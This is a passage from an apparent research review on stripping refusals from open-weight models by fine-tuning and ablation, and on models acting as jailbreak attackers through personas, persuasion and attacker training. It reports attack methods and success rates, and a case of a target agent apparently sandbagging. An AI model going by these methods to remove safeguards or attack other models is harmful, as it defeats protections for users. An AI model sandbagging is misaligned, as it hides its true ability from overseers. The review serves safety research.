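*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) found that low-rank training left models that take both images and text less safe than full training on the same data, even though low-rank training restricts the update. The difference largely went away when the researchers removed the harmful examples, which suggests that the models had learned more from those examples under low-rank training.

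In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) applied LoRA fine-tuning to Llama 2-Chat 70B, the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They used one graphics processor and spent less than $200, including the cost of producing the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), while the fine-tuned model refused 5 (0.6%). The fine-tuned model also answered most of 103 requests involving copyright, a subject the fine-tuning data did not cover. Its scores on two general tests each rose by about one percentage point, so the fine-tuning had not visibly damaged its other abilities.

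Lermen and colleagues had a person read all the fine-tuned model's answers, also searched them for stock refusal phrases, and reported the higher of the two refusal counts. This makes the 0.6% refusal rate more trustworthy than most such figures, although it measures willingness to answer and is little evidence of how useful the answers were. They withheld the weights, the data and the exact method.

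The cost then fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8B version in five minutes for less than 50 cents. Low-rank training also makes the result easy to share, because the changes to the weights fit in a file of under 100 megabytes that works with any copy of the original model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

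Someone who removes a model's refusals might then train it in dangerous skills. OpenAI examined both steps before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

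They began with reinforcement learning that rewarded the 120-billion-parameter version for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

They then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. One biology test asked long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the further-trained version scored above the human expert baseline. Some of the improvement across the biology tests came from removing refusals and some from added ability, including better use of a web browser. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused the test tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Training on hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level ones by less than the margin of error.

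Overall, the trained versions scored below OpenAI's o3 model on the company's own tests and roughly matched it on an outside group's biology tests. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers also judged gpt-oss to be below that level, and that OpenAI is not releasing the adversarially trained versions.

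OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and the result supported a release it wanted to make. However, it trained gpt-oss to be dangerous and did not do the same to the rival open-weight models in the comparison, which should have made gpt-oss look worse beside them. The larger limitation is that open-weight models have improved since August 2025. gpt-oss was still not very dangerous even after the full training an attacker might give it, but that may not be true of newer models.

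### Tests across many models

As of 2026, refusals do not appear to have become hard to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, most of them forms of fine-tuning. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general exam. The 21 included five models with extra training meant to make them resist tampering.

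These are worst cases, chosen from many attempts on each model, so they indicate what a persistent attacker could achieve rather than what a first attempt would. The limit on lost ability also matters because Hossain and colleagues found that, without it, some models received high harmfulness scores after losing so much ability that they might be of little practical help.

Microsoft (2026) reports that training on a single example was enough to undo the safety training of 15 open-weight models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that further training undermines refusals, though its results are less extreme. Low-rank training on harmful data gave attack success rates of 72% to 79% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and refusals collapsed similarly in the 14B model.

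Size has not offered protection either. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that the safety gap widens with size in models of up to 405 billion parameters.

### Who makes these models

People use "uncensored" for models with quite different origins. Hobbyists make most of the community uncensoring fine-tunes, which anyone can download. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models, including abliterated ones, that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. At least 1,055 producers published them, and 61% of those producers published only one.

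In the first 22 months of 10a Labs' count, people published about 89 original models with refusals removed each month. Making one required either a training run or some knowledge of the model's internals. In November 2025, a program that automated ablation came out, and output rose to about 338 a month. The program accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, so fine-tuning now produces less than half of them. The other 46% would still come to around 155 a month, more than the earlier 89, so the program does not explain the whole increase. These totals are approximate because 10a Labs found the models by keyword and had a language model classify them.

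Research attackers are models that researchers train for a particular experiment, such as the one Owiredu-Ashley used in *ADVERSA* or the 22 that Panfilov and colleagues compared. Researchers usually document the training and test how much refusal remains, but a community model may come with no reliable account of its training or remaining refusals.

The developer of a helpful-only model has the full training data and can leave out or remove refusals at any stage. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 in their biology tests to estimate the most an attacker could get from o3 through jailbreaks. They also use "helpful-only" for their version of gpt-oss with refusals trained away. A helpful-only model may therefore have learned to refuse and then unlearned it, which makes it technically similar to an uncensoring fine-tune, but made with far better resources.

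### Fine-tuning compared with ablation

Fine-tuning and ablation both take minutes on a model of modest size, so computing time is no longer a good reason to prefer either. *Badllama 3* tested a method related to ablation alongside ordinary fine-tuning. Ablation needs less data, since it requires requests but no example answers.

Ablation and fine-tuning change the weights more similarly than their descriptions suggest. Ablation replaces a matrix $W$ with $W-\hat{\mathbf r}\hat{\mathbf r}^{\top}W$. The subtracted part affects the output along only one direction, so ablation is also a low-rank correction. A researcher calculates this correction from the refusal direction, whereas fine-tuning learns whatever correction makes the example answers more probable. That correction may weaken refusal, but it can also teach the model the examples' tone, factual errors and common subjects.

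*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compares six fine-tuning methods on four models across ten categories of harm, and finds that the pattern of harms seems to depend mainly on the training data. Narrow training can also cause misbehaviour in areas the data didn't cover.

*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) provides the most direct comparison, applying fine-tuning and ablation to the same six models. Fine-tuning removed more refusals in three models, and ablation removed more in the other three. Fine-tuning had larger side effects. It increased the share of summaries containing factual errors by an average of 41.2 percentage points, while ablation reduced it by 1.7. Scores on a range of general tests fell by 13.4% after fine-tuning and by 2.2% after ablation.

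Those figures should not count against fine-tuning in general. Most of Halloran's training data had nothing to do with following instructions, and Llama 3.1 8B's score on one test of that ability fell from 79.9 to 30.9. Lermen and colleagues and OpenAI both removed almost all refusals by further training without a comparable loss. The damage probably came from Halloran's data and training method, which is a reason to be wary of any fine-tune whose data is unknown.

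*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) prefers ablation for research because training on a new dataset would make it hard to separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of the data. The paper aims to measure what a model loses through safety training in different languages. Outside research, people often fine-tune an abliterated model to repair lost abilities, so a model with "abliterated" in its name may also have learned new behaviors from training data.

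## Can a role assigned in a prompt do the job instead?

Assigning a role in a prompt often works, though less reliably than changing the weights. Researchers have used prompts alone to get many safety-trained models to act as attackers, including closed models whose weights outsiders can't edit. But prompting doesn't remove the refusal behavior from the weights, and the model sometimes starts refusing again in the middle of a test.

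Red teams use personas because even one can stop an attacker model from refusing to write attacks. Using many personas also makes the attacks more varied, because a pharmacist and a builder would ask a chatbot about different things.

### A cast of characters

Perez and colleagues found that automated attackers tend to repeat themselves. Many later methods reword a fixed list of harmful requests, so their results stay close to that list.

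*AutoRed* generates harmful instructions without starting from a list of them. It gave an attacker model, Mistral Large 2, short descriptions of people from a public collection and asked for harmful instructions from each person's point of view. It tried a first batch on six small models and scored each prompt by how many of them gave an unsafe answer. It then trained another model to predict this score, used the predictions to screen later prompts with less compute, and sent weak prompts back to the attacker for rewriting. The final "Hard" set has 820 prompts with a predicted score of 6.

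To measure variety, the researchers converted the prompts to vectors and averaged the difference between pairs. The Hard set scored 0.83, against 0.67 for the best of five rival methods and 0.29 for the worst. It also drew harmful answers from GPT-4o 82% of the time and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44% of the time. Four sets of more conventional harmful requests succeeded less than 10% of the time on every model.

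Those success rates should be read with some caution. When the researchers asked eight models whether the Hard prompts might lead to unsafe output, six flagged fewer than 20% of the prompts. *AutoRed* attributes this to prompts that hide their intent inside realistic technical questions. Alternatively, many of the questions may have been fairly harmless, and the only judge, Llama Guard 2, may have been too quick to call the answers unsafe.

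The researchers chose an attacker model with weak safety training, so the personas did not have to make it willing. They list this choice as a limitation because suitable attackers may become scarce as models get safer.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, prompted eight models with 2,285 personas to generate varied examples of hate speech for training detectors. The personas reduced refusals and produced more varied text than direct requests did. However, the prompts also presented the task as fiction, so the personas may not be the only cause of these results.

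### Why a role can change the answer

To a language model, a role is more text to take into account. Without one, the probability of an answer $a$ to a request $u$ is $p(a\mid u;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. A role $s$ changes it to

$$p(a\mid s,u;\theta).$$

Fine-tuning and ablation change $\theta$ instead. Anyone who deletes $s$ gets the original model back exactly.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known account of why the added text can matter so much. It proposes two ways in which safety training fails, the first of which is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. The paper cites a role-play prompt widely shared among ChatGPT users. The prompt's many instructions about how to play the character drew on the model's training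 to follow instructions, and its required format drew on pretraining, because a refusal would have been an unlikely continuation of the text.

The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The clearest example was a text encoding that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read. An unfamiliar role might also work partly this way, although Wei and colleagues treat role-play as a case of competing objectives.

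Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming. When the researchers reversed one attack's instructions to encourage the usual signs of refusal, it failed on every prompt. The attack therefore depended on what the instructions asked for, and a long and strange list of rules was not enough.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B for the effect of a persona. They computed a direction for a compliant persona by subtracting averages, much as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. Adding it to Llama's activations cut refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97% to 2%. The two directions were nearly perpendicular, so the persona did not simply cancel the refusal signal. Adding the refusal direction as well brought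 some refusals back, but only at late layers. They conclude that the model still computes refusal, and that the persona controls whether it reaches the output.

Zhong and Li's most striking evidence is that removing the persona direction returned refusals to 97%. It is weaker than it looks because they removed the direction at the layer where they had added it, which largely undoes the addition. Removing it at a slightly later layer is a better test, and this still brought refusals back to 86%, while removing a random direction left them at 2%. Under the persona, 56% of Llama's answers neither refused nor properly complied, and many were incoherent. A role in a prompt may also work differently from a direct change to the activations.

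*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also separates persona from refusal, mainly in models that are not transformers. Role-play attacks succeeded 38% of the time when the researchers strengthened refusal alone, and 17.5% when they also suppressed the persona direction. But in the two transformers tested, the persona and refusal directions were similar, so this separation may not apply to most chatbots.

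### Roles since 2023

Wei and colleagues tested models that are now long out of date, and they noted that developers were already updating their models against known jailbreaks. Some kinds of role now seem to have less effect. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, gave 16 models 15 demographic personas and found that the personas affected refusals less in more capable models. However, they tested needless refusals of ordinary tasks, so their results are only indirect evidence about harmful requests. A role can also make a model refuse more. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), casting a model as a safety monitor raised refusals on a jailbreak benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%.

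Telling a model that the task is red-teaming is often not enough to make it comply. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) tried several models as attackers and found that only the Qwen 3 family complied consistently. Llama 3.3 70B produced usable attacks for 16% to 21% of 100 harmful goals, depending on the target, and most of those attacks were weak.

### Persuading a model to attack

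A longer argument can work better than a brief explanation. In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) had an experienced human red-teamer talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet until it agreed to help. The red-teamer argued, broadly, that testing models this way helps safety more than it does harm. The researchers avoided fiction and disguise because they wanted Claude, as the attacker, to help knowingly, which let them give it plain instructions afterwards. They then reused the conversation, unedited, with other models.

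It worked on ten of the twelve other models tested, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model passed if it agreed and could write some jailbreak prompts, which is a fairly low bar. One failure was the earlier, June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which usually refused and often went back to refusing after it had agreed. The other was DeepSeek-R1, which treated the harmful goal as a request to itself.

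The main test used 200 harmful behaviours. The attacker planned an approach, talked to the target and received a judge's verdict, then tried again with access to its earlier failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded against GPT-4o on 97.5% of the behaviours. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a summary by Scale AI, where the researchers work, gives 98% for human red-teamers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target, and the best attacker against it, o3, succeeded on 60.5% of the behaviours.

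These rates reflect many attempts at each behaviour. Each attacker had up to ten rounds with strategies of its own choosing, then up to ten with each of eight strategies written by human experts, so a single behaviour could take up to ninety conversations. No attacker succeeded in its first round against GPT-4o. The persuaded models were useful attackers, but the experts' strategies account for part of their success.

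When Kritz and colleagues let attackers assess their own success, the attackers reported many false successes. The researchers switched to GPT-4o for feedback and used o3 for the final count, with a separate prompt that no attacker saw. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that o3 judged attacks it had written itself.

### Reasoning models as autonomous attackers

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can take on the role with much less preparation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four such models a single system prompt containing a harmful goal and general advice on persuasion. Each model then held ten-turn conversations with nine target models, without further human help. The researchers used 70 harmful requests in seven areas, including cybercrime and weapons. Three judge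 models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and only a 5 counted as success.

| Attacker | Requests with a top harm score |
|---|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

The percentages are shares of the 70 requests, so a request seems to count if the attacker succeeded against any of the nine targets. The study's headline figure of 97% is looser still, because a request counts if any attacker succeeded against any target. Across all four attackers, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so for only 3%.

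The attackers did outperform plain requests. When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, even the most compliant target gave a top-scoring answer only about 4% of the time. But that control used one message per request, so it doesn't show how much of the attackers' advantage came from persuasion and how much came from having ten turns.

Qwen3 did badly partly because it did not stay in its role. It often told the target its strategy, and sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in its role for longer, but sometimes refused to continue once it recognised that a jailbreak had succeeded.

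How well a model plays the attacker depends heavily on the prompt. Hagendorff and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 was the best attacker and a large Qwen3 model the worst. But Kritz and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 unusable with the conversation they wrote, and Rahman and colleagues found only smaller models from the Qwen3 model's family dependable. If a model refuses the role under one prompt, a red team therefore has little evidence about whether it would accept under another.

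### When the role lapses

The rest of the conversation can also affect whether a model refuses. In *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) tested models working as agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. After each failed attack, the target explained why the attack had failed. The researchers then asked for the next attack from either a separate session of the same model or the session that had just been attacked. Refusals affected 13.9% of tasks with a separate session and 47.8% with the target's own session. For GPT-5.1 in one agent framework, refusals rose from near zero to 84%. The underlying model was the same in each comparison, so the difference came from the context.

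A count of refusals can miss some lapses. In a different framework, GPT-5.1 refused in only 3.6% of tasks when it wrote the attacks in its own session, but the success rate for direct attacks still fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues say this is consistent with sandbagging, or performing below one's ability without admitting it. The model may also have written worse attacks because the session was full of material from another task.

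Kritz and colleagues likewise saw attackers agree to help and later "regret" it. o3 tended to do this after the target had already responded, so it did little to reduce o3's usefulness.

### Prompting compared with changing the weights

A role's main advantage is that it works on closed models. Kritz and colleagues focused on these because they were the most capable available, and because fine-tuning can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A long persuasive prompt may not be worth the effort for a red team that already has the weights.

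Assigning a role in a prompt also creates no modified model for someone else to download. The prompt can still spread, and one that works on ten models is worth keeping private. Scale AI withheld the details of its attack.

A role assigned in a prompt does not change the weights, so it cannot cause the kind of lasting damage that Halloran measured after fine-tuning, but it can still affect performance while in use. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports that expert roles can make answers less accurate, so a red team would need to test its attacker with the role in place.

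A provider can also replace a closed model at any time, and a role prompt that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have names that differ only by a date, but one usually refused the role and the other accepted it. Such replacements make results hard to compare over time, because a change in the attacker can look like a change in the target. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it.

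Prompting a closed model to write attacks may also breach its provider's terms. Kritz and colleagues say their tests complied with the terms of use, but other red teams would have to check the terms for each model they use.

Developers with full access to a model have less reason to rely on a role assigned in a prompt. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a dedicated attacker that OpenAI trained for use against new models and in settings that were not part of the attacker's training.

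### What a role reveals about refusal training

If added text can make a model help with something it normally refuses, the model still has the ability to help after refusal training. The training made refusal likely in some contexts, and the role creates a context where it is less likely. This is consistent with the results from ablation and fine-tuning, but it does not show that all three methods act on the same mechanism or how deeply refusal training changes a model.

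A model that accepts a role hasn't always failed its safety training. The attacker models in Kritz and colleagues' study agreed to help with safety testing, and that was what they were doing. A human expert might have agreed for the same reasons. A model that agrees to help with testing may still refuse to give the same user instructions for making a weapon. Kritz and colleagues chose their approach partly because such answers were still difficult to get directly.

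But users may be able to get those answers through a model that is willing to write attacks. A user can persuade the model to write them and then direct them at another copy of the same model. Kritz and colleagues tried this with 50 harmful behaviours and found that newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were more vulnerable to their own attacks than models released a year earlier. This may be because the newer models were better attackers, rather than because their safeguards were weaker. Even so, a developer that trains a model to refuse harmful requests but leaves it willing to write jailbreaks has protected it only against direct requests.

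## Does a model without refusals make a better red-teamer?

Removing a model's refusals makes it a better red-teamer only if the model keeps enough of its skill at writing attacks. The most direct evidence comes from Halloran, who tested six small models as attackers before and after removing their refusals with two methods. One method raised the attack success rate in every comparison, and the other lowered it in half of them.

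### Willingness and skill

An attacker model contributes nothing when it refuses a task, and nothing when it writes an attack that fails. If it attempts a share $w$ of its tasks and succeeds in a share $s$ of those attempts, its overall success rate is

$$w\times s.$$

Suppose a model attempts 40% of tasks and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so it succeeds in 12% of tasks overall. Removing its refusals makes it attempt every task but lowers its success rate per attempt from 30% to 20%. It now succeeds in 20% of tasks overall. If its success rate per attempt had fallen to 12%, removing refusals would have made no difference overall, and any larger drop would have made it a worse attacker than before.

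Removing refusals makes a model a better red-teamer if the model keeps a larger fraction of its skill than the fraction of tasks it used to attempt. A model that refused to write attacks as often as GPT-4 did in Owiredu-Ashley's preliminary tests could lose most of its skill and still be a better red-teamer. A model that already attempts 95% of tasks, perhaps because of a persona prompt, can lose only 5% of its skill before removal makes it worse.

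Red teams usually allow several attempts per task, so the benefit of removing refusals depends on whether the model refuses at random or always refuses the same tasks. With 20 attempts per task, the model in the example would succeed at least once on 92% of tasks if it refused at random, and removing refusals would raise that only to 99%. If it always refused the same 60% of tasks, it could succeed on at most 40%, and removing refusals would raise that to 99%. Removal therefore helps most when a model consistently refuses particular subjects, which may be the ones a red team most needs to test.

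A model that no longer refuses can also fail at red-teaming. After Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned their attackers to remove refusals, many of the models began answering the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt to get the target to answer it. The researchers had to train them further on ordinary instructions to correct this. Owiredu-Ashley's fine-tuned attacker was trained on single prompts, and it sometimes drifted from its objective in conversations of up to ten rounds.

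### The same model before and after

Halloran's six models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and three were reasoning models. The original and modified versions of each model attacked two targets, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, using an automated loop much like PAIR. The attackers had 200 goals from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful behaviours, and up to 20 tries at each.

One kind of removal raised the success rate in all 12 comparisons, by 3 to 29 percentage points and by 11 on average. The other raised it in six and lowered it in six. Its effect ranged from a gain of 41 points to a loss of 29, with an average loss of 3.

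Differences in willingness do not explain this split. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B originally refused 81% of direct harmful requests. One modified version still refused 71%, yet it attacked both targets more successfully than the original. The other refused only 35%, but its success rate fell by 18 points against one target and 29 against the other, presumably because it lost more skill than it gained in willingness.

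A model's refusal rate on harmful requests also doesn't reliably predict whether it will write attacks. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused 98% of direct harmful requests, but as an attacker it succeeded on about 60% of the goals. Removing its refusals raised that success rate by at most 5.5 points. The 20 tries may have hidden some refusals, but the model clearly wrote attacks much of the time.

With 200 goals, a difference of less than about ten points between two attackers could easily be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for an increase in all twelve comparisons, although they share goals and targets and so are not independent. Scoring mistakes are a bigger worry, because Llama 3.1 8B scored every answer, and a high enough score ended the loop and counted as a success. Every attacker therefore had up to 20 chances to benefit from a mistake. Both targets were also small, so a gain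 against them may not carry over to a leading model.

*Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) examined a similar question in security testing, using agents that look for and exploit software flaws. It compared two recent open-weight models, one from the DeepSeek family and one from the GLM family, with abliterated versions that others had published. The agents had 78 tasks involving real flaws in web applications and 120 that required an input that would crash a vulnerable program. Software checked the results, so they did not depend on a judge model that could make mistakes.

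The abliterated DeepSeek model did 3.8 points worse on the first set and 1.7 points better on the second, and either difference could be due to chance. The two GLM models tied on the first set. On the second, the abliterated version solved 36 tasks and the original 22, a difference that remained statistically significant after correcting for four comparisons. But the original GLM model did better in results from outside providers on the same 120 tasks, although the software and possibly the model versions were different.

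The GLM model's gain may have had nothing to do with refusals. Zabihi and Pelaseyed had a language model review excerpts from 650 runs by the original models. It reviewed them twice and found no refusals, but the excerpts were incomplete and the same model did both reviews, so it could have missed refusals. The published modified versions may also differ from the originals in ways other than their refusals. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (2026) describes similar pairs as "not clean causal counterfactuals". Halloran made the modified versions for the comparison, which avoids some of this uncertainty.

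Comparisons between different models are even harder to interpret. *Exploring Straightforward Methods for Automatic Conversational Red-Teaming* (Kour, Zwerdling and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tested four off-the-shelf models: two sizes of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. None had extra training to make it misbehave. Each model attacked all four, including itself, in five-turn conversations about 100 harmful questions, and a judge scored the worst answer in each conversation from 1 to 5.

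Mixtral was the best attacker, with an average score of 1.84, while the other three scored between 1.39 and 1.51. It was also the easiest target, which Kour and colleagues attribute to limited safety training. The ranking by attacking ability closely matched the ranking by vulnerability, with a correlation of 0.67, but with only four models, a match at least that close would occur by chance one time in six. The models also differ in size, design and training data, so weak safety training is only one possible reason for Mixtral's success.

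### Capability among willing attackers

Panfilov and colleagues avoided the problem by removing refusals from all their attackers, which were 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They then used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which gave more than 600 pairs of attacker and target.

The attackers worked on the first 50 behaviours in HarmBench, with up to 25 attempts at each. The researchers used four attack methods, though not on every pair:

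- PAIR rewrites a prompt in response to the target's answers.
- TAP does the same along several branches at once and keeps only the most promising.
- PAP draws on a stock of persuasion strategies and does not learn from failed attempts.
- Crescendo builds up to the request over several turns.

A separate judge, outside the attack loop, read every answer. For each pair, the researchers used the result of whichever method had worked best.

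An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its general capability, measured by its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Success against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's score of about 62%, then fell quickly once the target scored higher.

To describe this pattern, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap between an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$ as

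$$\delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is zero when the two scores are equal and negative when the target is more capable. If $q$ is the attack success rate, their model is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=k\,\delta+b,$$

and the median values across targets were $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. According to this formula, an attacker scoring 62% succeeds on 68% of behaviours against a target scoring 40%, on 31% against a target equal to itself, and on 9% against a target scoring 80%.

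The formula describes a typical target, but four early Llama models, the three Llama 2 chat models and Llama 3 8B, resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted. The researchers excluded these four when they calculated the median. Later Llama models fit the general pattern. Llama 2 is known for refusing even harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have been trained against such attacks. Heavy safety training can therefore protect a model from more capable attackers.

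The curve for the Qwen 2.5 family also predicted results for closed reasoning models that the researchers had not used to fit it. All the attackers succeeded more often on a second set of requests, which were more clearly harmful, but the relationship with capability was similar. The choice of test requests therefore strongly affects success rates, even when it doesn't change how the attackers rank.

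#### The judge's role

Panfilov and colleagues tested whether a better judge leads to better attacks in a loop like PAIR, which sends the judge's scores back to the attacker. They kept the attacker fixed and changed the judge. The choice of judge made almost no difference when they counted a success on any of the 25 attempts, so better judges did not help the attacker write better attacks. More capable judges did better when only the prompt they had rated highest counted, because they helped to pick out the best attack. A red team that can check every answer afterwards therefore has little reason to pay for an expensive judge inside the loop.

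Comparisons between attackers from different studies still depend on which judge made the final count of successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six approaches to judging harm across 76 red-teaming studies.

#### Social skill and human red-teamers

Attack success correlated more strongly with exam scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may use the same understanding of people that makes someone persuasive. The evidence for this is weak because capable models score well on almost everything and a multiple-choice exam does not test persuasion.

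They also used the formula to predict how often human red-teamers will succeed, representing a human as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8%. They predicted that the success rate will keep falling as models overtake people. On the median curve, such a person would succeed on 31% of behaviours against an equally capable target, 11% against one scoring 95%, and 2% against one scoring 98%.

This forecast is much less certain than the results for models because no human took part in the study. People carry what they learn from one attack to the next, and they invent methods that these four loops do not contain. The exam is also a poor measure near the top of its scale, where a few extra correct answers produce a large capability gap. The forecast is better read as a prediction that a red team with fixed methods and abilities will find fewer failures as its targets improve.

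#### What the study leaves open

Every attacker had its refusals removed, so refusals could not distort the comparison between them. But the study cannot show how much removal helped, because it did not run the same attacks with the original models as attackers.

Removing refusals may help indirectly if it lets a red team use a stronger model. Vicuna-13B, a common attacker in early studies, scored 25% on the exam, while the modified Qwen 2.5 72B scored 62%. Against a target that also scores 62%, the median curve gives success rates of 3% for Vicuna and 31% for the Qwen model. Most of that gain comes from the extra capability, and removing refusals contributes little if the stronger model would have done the work anyway.

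The modified models kept their general knowledge, with exam scores changing by no more than four points, but 20 of the 22 became worse at following instructions. An attacker has to follow instructions to stay on task and write in the format the loop requires, and the researchers counted badly formatted attempts as failures.

### Training an attacker for the task

Another option is to train a model to write attacks. This training can start with an ordinary safety-trained model because it rewards successful attacks and never refusals. The model therefore becomes both more willing to write attacks and better at writing them.

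*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from NVIDIA, started with Qwen3 8B without first removing its refusals. It aimed to train a model that could attack any goal described in plain language. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples, possible ways to disguise the request, and a marking scheme. Qwen3 8B then wrote attacks, a target model answered them, and a judge applied the marking scheme. Reinforcement learning gave the highest reward to successful attacks, less to well-formed failures, and the least to output with no usable attack.

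The attacker's success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training, but only from 21% to 29% on goals it had not trained on. Another version of the attacker reached 38% on those new goals. The gap between familiar and new goals may be overstated, because a language model judged success on the familiar goals while simple programs checked the new ones. Even so, most of what the attacker learned seems to have been specific to its training goals.

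The starting figure of 34% also shows that the safety-trained model attacked at least a third of the time before any training as an attacker. The researchers leave the effect of safety training on an attacker to future work, so the study does not show whether a model without refusals would have ended up a better attacker.

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) also started from a safety-trained model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They first trained it to imitate existing attacks, then rewarded it for varied attacks that kept to the goal, and finally for attacks that worked. Early in training, the attacker would almost never succeed against the real target, so they started it on deliberately weakened copies and moved it on to stronger ones. The resulting attacker succeeded on 62% of HarmBench behaviours against GPT-4o, compared with 35% for PAIR in the same study. Against Claude 3.5, it succeeded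 on 36%, compared with 18.5% for PAIR. An attacker trained without the imitation stage reached 53.5% against GPT-4o and 31% against Claude 3.5, so imitation helped, but most of the advantage over PAIR remained without it.

An attacker can also learn alongside its target. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender against each other, mainly to make the defender safer. With ten prompts per behaviour and no feedback from the target, the attacker performed about as well as established methods such as PAIR and TAP. It succeeded on nearly 56% of behaviours against Qwen 2.5 7B.

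#### GPT-Red

OpenAI used the same idea on a far larger scale for *GPT-Red*, which it described in July 2026. GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections and plants them in places like emails and web pages. It was trained from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, using about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models.

In each round of training, the attacker received a goal and one place where it could insert text. It could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. OpenAI rewarded the attacker if the attack worked and the defender if it resisted and still completed its original task, so each had to improve as the other did.

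The variety of defenders mattered because an attacker trained against only one often settled on a narrow set of tricks. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker became good against that defender but worse against others. In another experiment, an early version of the attacker was trained against nine defenders. The attacks it found against one often failed when replayed against the other eight, which suggests that it had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

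OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with people, using scenarios from a public competition in 2025 and GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5, with no special training and a single attempt, did about as well as the human competitors. It did better when it could test its drafts on the target, but GPT-Red did best. On ten other tasks that involved stealing simulated data, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the hard ones.

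These results are strong evidence that training for the task adds skill, since GPT-5.5 was already a competent attacker. They are weaker evidence about humans, and OpenAI notes that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. GPT-Red also had less training on getting models to answer harmful requests, which is what most of the other studies measure.

Refusals seem to have been a minor consideration for OpenAI. It used a helpful-only model as the attacker in its smaller controlled experiments, but it built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5. An outside team could not repeat this at the same scale, so it would have to either train a small attacker, which may transfer poorly to new goals, or find or make a more capable model that will carry out attacks.

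### Variety and realism

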